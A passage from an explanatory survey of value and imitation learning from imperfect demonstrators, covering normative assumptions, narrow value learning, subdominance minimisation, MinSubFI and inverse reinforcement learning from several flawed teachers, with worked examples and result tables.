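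*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that if two physical theories always make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. With rewards the choice matters, because the learner acts on them. With a reward of −1 per minute it takes the side street, and with a reward of +1 it goes round in circles. The objection weakens the conjecture, but the bound on the odds still holds, and observation still can't improve them.

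Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The learner may not need to know what a person ultimately wants. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious learner infers preferences about the very long term, so that it could keep pursuing a person's goals after they die. A narrow learner infers the person's smaller, current goals, such as scheduling an appointment.

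Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the terms slightly differently. For him, narrow value learning means producing the behaviour people want in some domain, without expecting it to carry over to new situations. Most inverse reinforcement learning is narrow in this sense. The simplest case of narrow value learning is pure imitation, which can't do better than the person it copies. But a system that learns from people's judgments can outperform them, because people often recognise a good performance that they couldn't give themselves.

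The same essay argues that the narrow approach can achieve more than it seems to. People have some clear intermediate goals, such as understanding the world better or staying in control of the AI systems they use, and a learner could pursue these ingeniously. But intermediate goals can stop being useful when circumstances change. While the bridge was shut, the commuter aimed to reach the last exit before it. A learner that adopted this goal might reach the exit faster than the commuter ever did, but it would keep going there after the bridge reopened. To know when to stop, it would need some idea of why the commuter took the exit. Narrow learning is therefore safest where the task stays the same, and it becomes more ambitious as the range of circumstances grows.

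### Beating every demonstration at once

In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) avoid modelling the demonstrator's errors, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason. Their learner tries to do better than each demonstration on every feature that matters, so that it is better however the demonstrator weighs those features.

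The features measure costs, so lower is better. For a learner's trajectory ξ, a demonstration ξ̃ and a feature f_k, the *subdominance* is

max( α_k · (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + 1, 0 )

The *hinge* is the maximum with zero, so the learner gains nothing by extending a lead that is already large enough. The 1 creates a *margin*, so a tie gives a subdominance of 1, and the value reaches zero only when the learner's cost is lower by at least 1/α_k. Beating the training demonstrations by a margin makes the learner more likely to beat new ones. The total subdominance is either the sum over the features or the largest single value.

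Suppose the total is zero for some demonstration. If the demonstrator's true cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w_k, the learner's cost minus the demonstrator's is

Σ w_k · (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃))

Every bracket is negative and every weight is zero or positive, so the sum can't be positive. The learner therefore does at least as well as the demonstrators under every cost that weights the features non-negatively. This holds even if each demonstrator had different weights, and regardless of why they fell short. Syed and Schapire's learner has a similar guarantee, but only against the average of the demonstrations.

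Subdominance is also part of an ordinary measure of imitation, the total absolute difference between the learner's features and the demonstration's. If we weight each feature by α_k and leave out the margin, this total equals the demonstration's cost minus the learner's, plus twice the subdominance. The cost difference should be large when a learner outperforms a poor demonstration, so Ziebart and colleagues minimise only the subdominance.

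### A landing with two features

One example is a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. The two features are its distance from the centre at touchdown and how much it rotates on the way down. In this example, with made-up numbers, the learner lands 3 metres from the centre with a rotation of 5. If α is 0.5 for distance and 1 for rotation, the required leads are 2 metres and 1 unit of rotation.

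| Demonstration | Distance | Rotation | Subdominance for distance | Subdominance for rotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clumsy | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precise | 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The learner beats the steady landing on both features, but its 1-metre lead in distance is only half the margin. It doesn't beat the precise landing on distance. If the two features count equally, the learner's cost is 8 and the precise pilot's is 11, but if distance counts five times as much as rotation, the costs are 20 and 19. Landing at the centre with a rotation of 5 would bring all three totals to zero.

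The clumsy landing could be ten times worse without changing the learner's target, whereas a learner that matched the average features would then land much further from the pad. The target depends only on the good demonstrations that the learner hasn't yet beaten by the full margin.

Often no trajectory can beat every demonstration. Climbing the barrier takes fewer steps, while the detour avoids it, so neither robot's route beats the other on both features. When this happens, the learner has to minimise the average subdominance. Training also adjusts the α values, since the required margins depend on them.

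Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people, each moving a computer cursor to 300 targets. The six features were squared distance, speed and acceleration, measured along the line to the target and across it. The learner's movements were at least as good on all six features as 78% of the human movements held back for testing. The figure was 50% for the best movements under a reward inferred by maximum entropy, or at most 72% after they removed slow recordings from the training data. When they removed more than about 70% of the training recordings, however, the maximum entropy method did better than subdominance minimisation. We would have learned less if they had removed good and bad recordings alike, because task time is a fairly reliable sign of quality here and many tasks have no such sign.

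### Demonstrators who settle for good enough

The 2022 method learns cost weights and then plans the best trajectory under them, which is impractical for many tasks. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) trained a classifier directly on the subdominance, so that its decisions would beat the reference decisions on accuracy and three measures of fairness. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah (a different Shah), Agadakos and colleagues (2025) did the same for control tasks.

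The argument starts from Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, which holds that people facing a hard task often settle for an acceptable result. A demonstration is then evidence of what the demonstrator would accept, rather than of the best they could imagine. If the learner has zero subdominance against a demonstration, the demonstrator should accept the learner's behaviour too.

The MinSubFI algorithm runs the current policy, compares its trajectories with the demonstrations on each feature, and computes the subdominance. It then uses standard reinforcement learning to make actions that lead to lower subdominance more likely. It repeats these steps without inferring a reward. Training starts from a policy that an offline version has learned from the demonstrations alone. Other versions compare short stretches of a trajectory, so that the learner can benefit from a good stretch of a poor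 demonstration.

Shah and colleagues used five simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, produced by a deliberately mediocre policy. For the lander, they also collected demonstrations from inexperienced people using a game controller. The baselines included cloning, GAIL, AIRL and T-REX, which infers a reward from demonstrations that somebody has ranked by quality. These are the average true scores over three training runs:

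| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | T-REX with the same features | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 70 | 200 | 199 | 198 |
| Lander | 113 | 164 | 256 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 671 | 601 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,283 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 526 | 489 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lander, human demonstrations | 173 | −75 | −254 | −310 | 193 |

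MinSubFI was the only method in the table that beat the average demonstration on every task. AIRL beat it only on the half-cheetah. But with human demonstrations the improvement was small, and the two versions that used short stretches scored only 6 and −76.

Shah and colleagues also compared how often a learner's trajectory beat a demonstration on all the features with how often one demonstration beat another. For MinSubFI, the ratio of the first rate to the second was between 1.03 and 2.64 on the five tasks with simulated demonstrators. The baselines were erratic; GAIL's ratio was 6.4 on the hopper but zero on the lander and the walker.

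That 6.4 is a reason to distrust the features. GAIL's hopper beat the demonstrations on every feature unusually often, yet its true score was lower than theirs. T-REX had the highest score on the same task without ever beating a demonstration on all the features. So the features can't have captured everything the true score rewards. One possible reason for the mismatch is that costs add up over time, so a hopper that soon falls over accumulates little cost.

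The guarantee assumes that the designer knows which features matter and which direction is better for each. The lander's features covered position, speed and tilt but not fuel, so a learner could beat a pilot who saves fuel on all of them while burning far more. A feature such as a car's speed may have no better direction, so the designer has to replace it with, say, the distance from a suitable speed. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Fixing the direction rules out the reversed reward, so the designer no longer needs a theory of human error. One version of MinSubFI learned its features from judgments of which demonstrations were acceptable. It had the best score on the walker, 2,592, but scored −269 on the lander.

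### Several imperfect demonstrators

When demonstrators make different mistakes, combining their demonstrations can help a learner correct for those mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each teacher's reward is a random variation on a single underlying reward. They show that a learner is then close to optimal for the underlying reward if it matches the teachers' feature expectations. This works because random variations tend to cancel out, but a bias shared by all the teachers would remain.

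Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a feasible reward set that allows for mistakes, as Lazzati and colleagues do. For each demonstrator, someone declares an upper limit on how far their total reward can fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

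Suppose a route has three junctions, and the good turn at each is worth 1 more than the bad one. Three drivers each take the bad turn at a different junction, so each falls 1 short of the best total. The learner doesn't know which turns are good, but it does know that the sizes of the three differences add up to 3. What it can infer depends on the declared limit:

| Declared limit for each driver | Rewards that fit |
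|---|---|
| 0.9 | None |
| 1 | Only the true one |
| 1.5 | Also some that treat both turns at one junction as equally good |
| 2 | Also the exact reverse of the true one |

With the right limit, the learner can recover the reward exactly from three drivers who all make mistakes. A majority vote would also find the good turns, but not what they are worth. With a limit of 2, the learner can't even tell good turns from bad. The declared limits therefore supply information about the drivers' errors that the recordings don't contain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance, which requires a separate way to measure it.

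One theorem shows that the remaining rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and the limits are small. A second theorem holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limits together rule out every badly wrong reward. A constant reward can still fit, so the learner picks the reward under which the demonstrators beat a weak baseline policy by the largest margin.

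In one test, Kim and colleagues used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the best route on foot. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, so lower is better. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy fits the combined data, in which most demonstrators walk past any given portal. Their method applies each demonstrator's limit separately, so the 19 who don't use a portal don't outweigh the one who does.

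They also tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each problem required a chain of one to five calls to arithmetic tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made a dummy call in place of the others. The researchers trained the model to score answers, then checked how often it scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. On average, it did so 70% of the time with their method and 32% with maximum entropy, which is worse than guessing. When all five demonstrators are included, four of them replace any given tool with a dummy call, so a method that rewards common behaviour learns to prefer dummy calls.

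The win rate of Kim and colleagues' method rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five, so more than half of its advantage over guessing didn't come from combining demonstrators. That part probably came from the comparison with a weak baseline. The test also measured only how the model ranked answers that someone else had written. Kim and colleagues didn't use the scores to train a model that produces its own answers, so the test doesn't show whether such a model would outperform its demonstrators.
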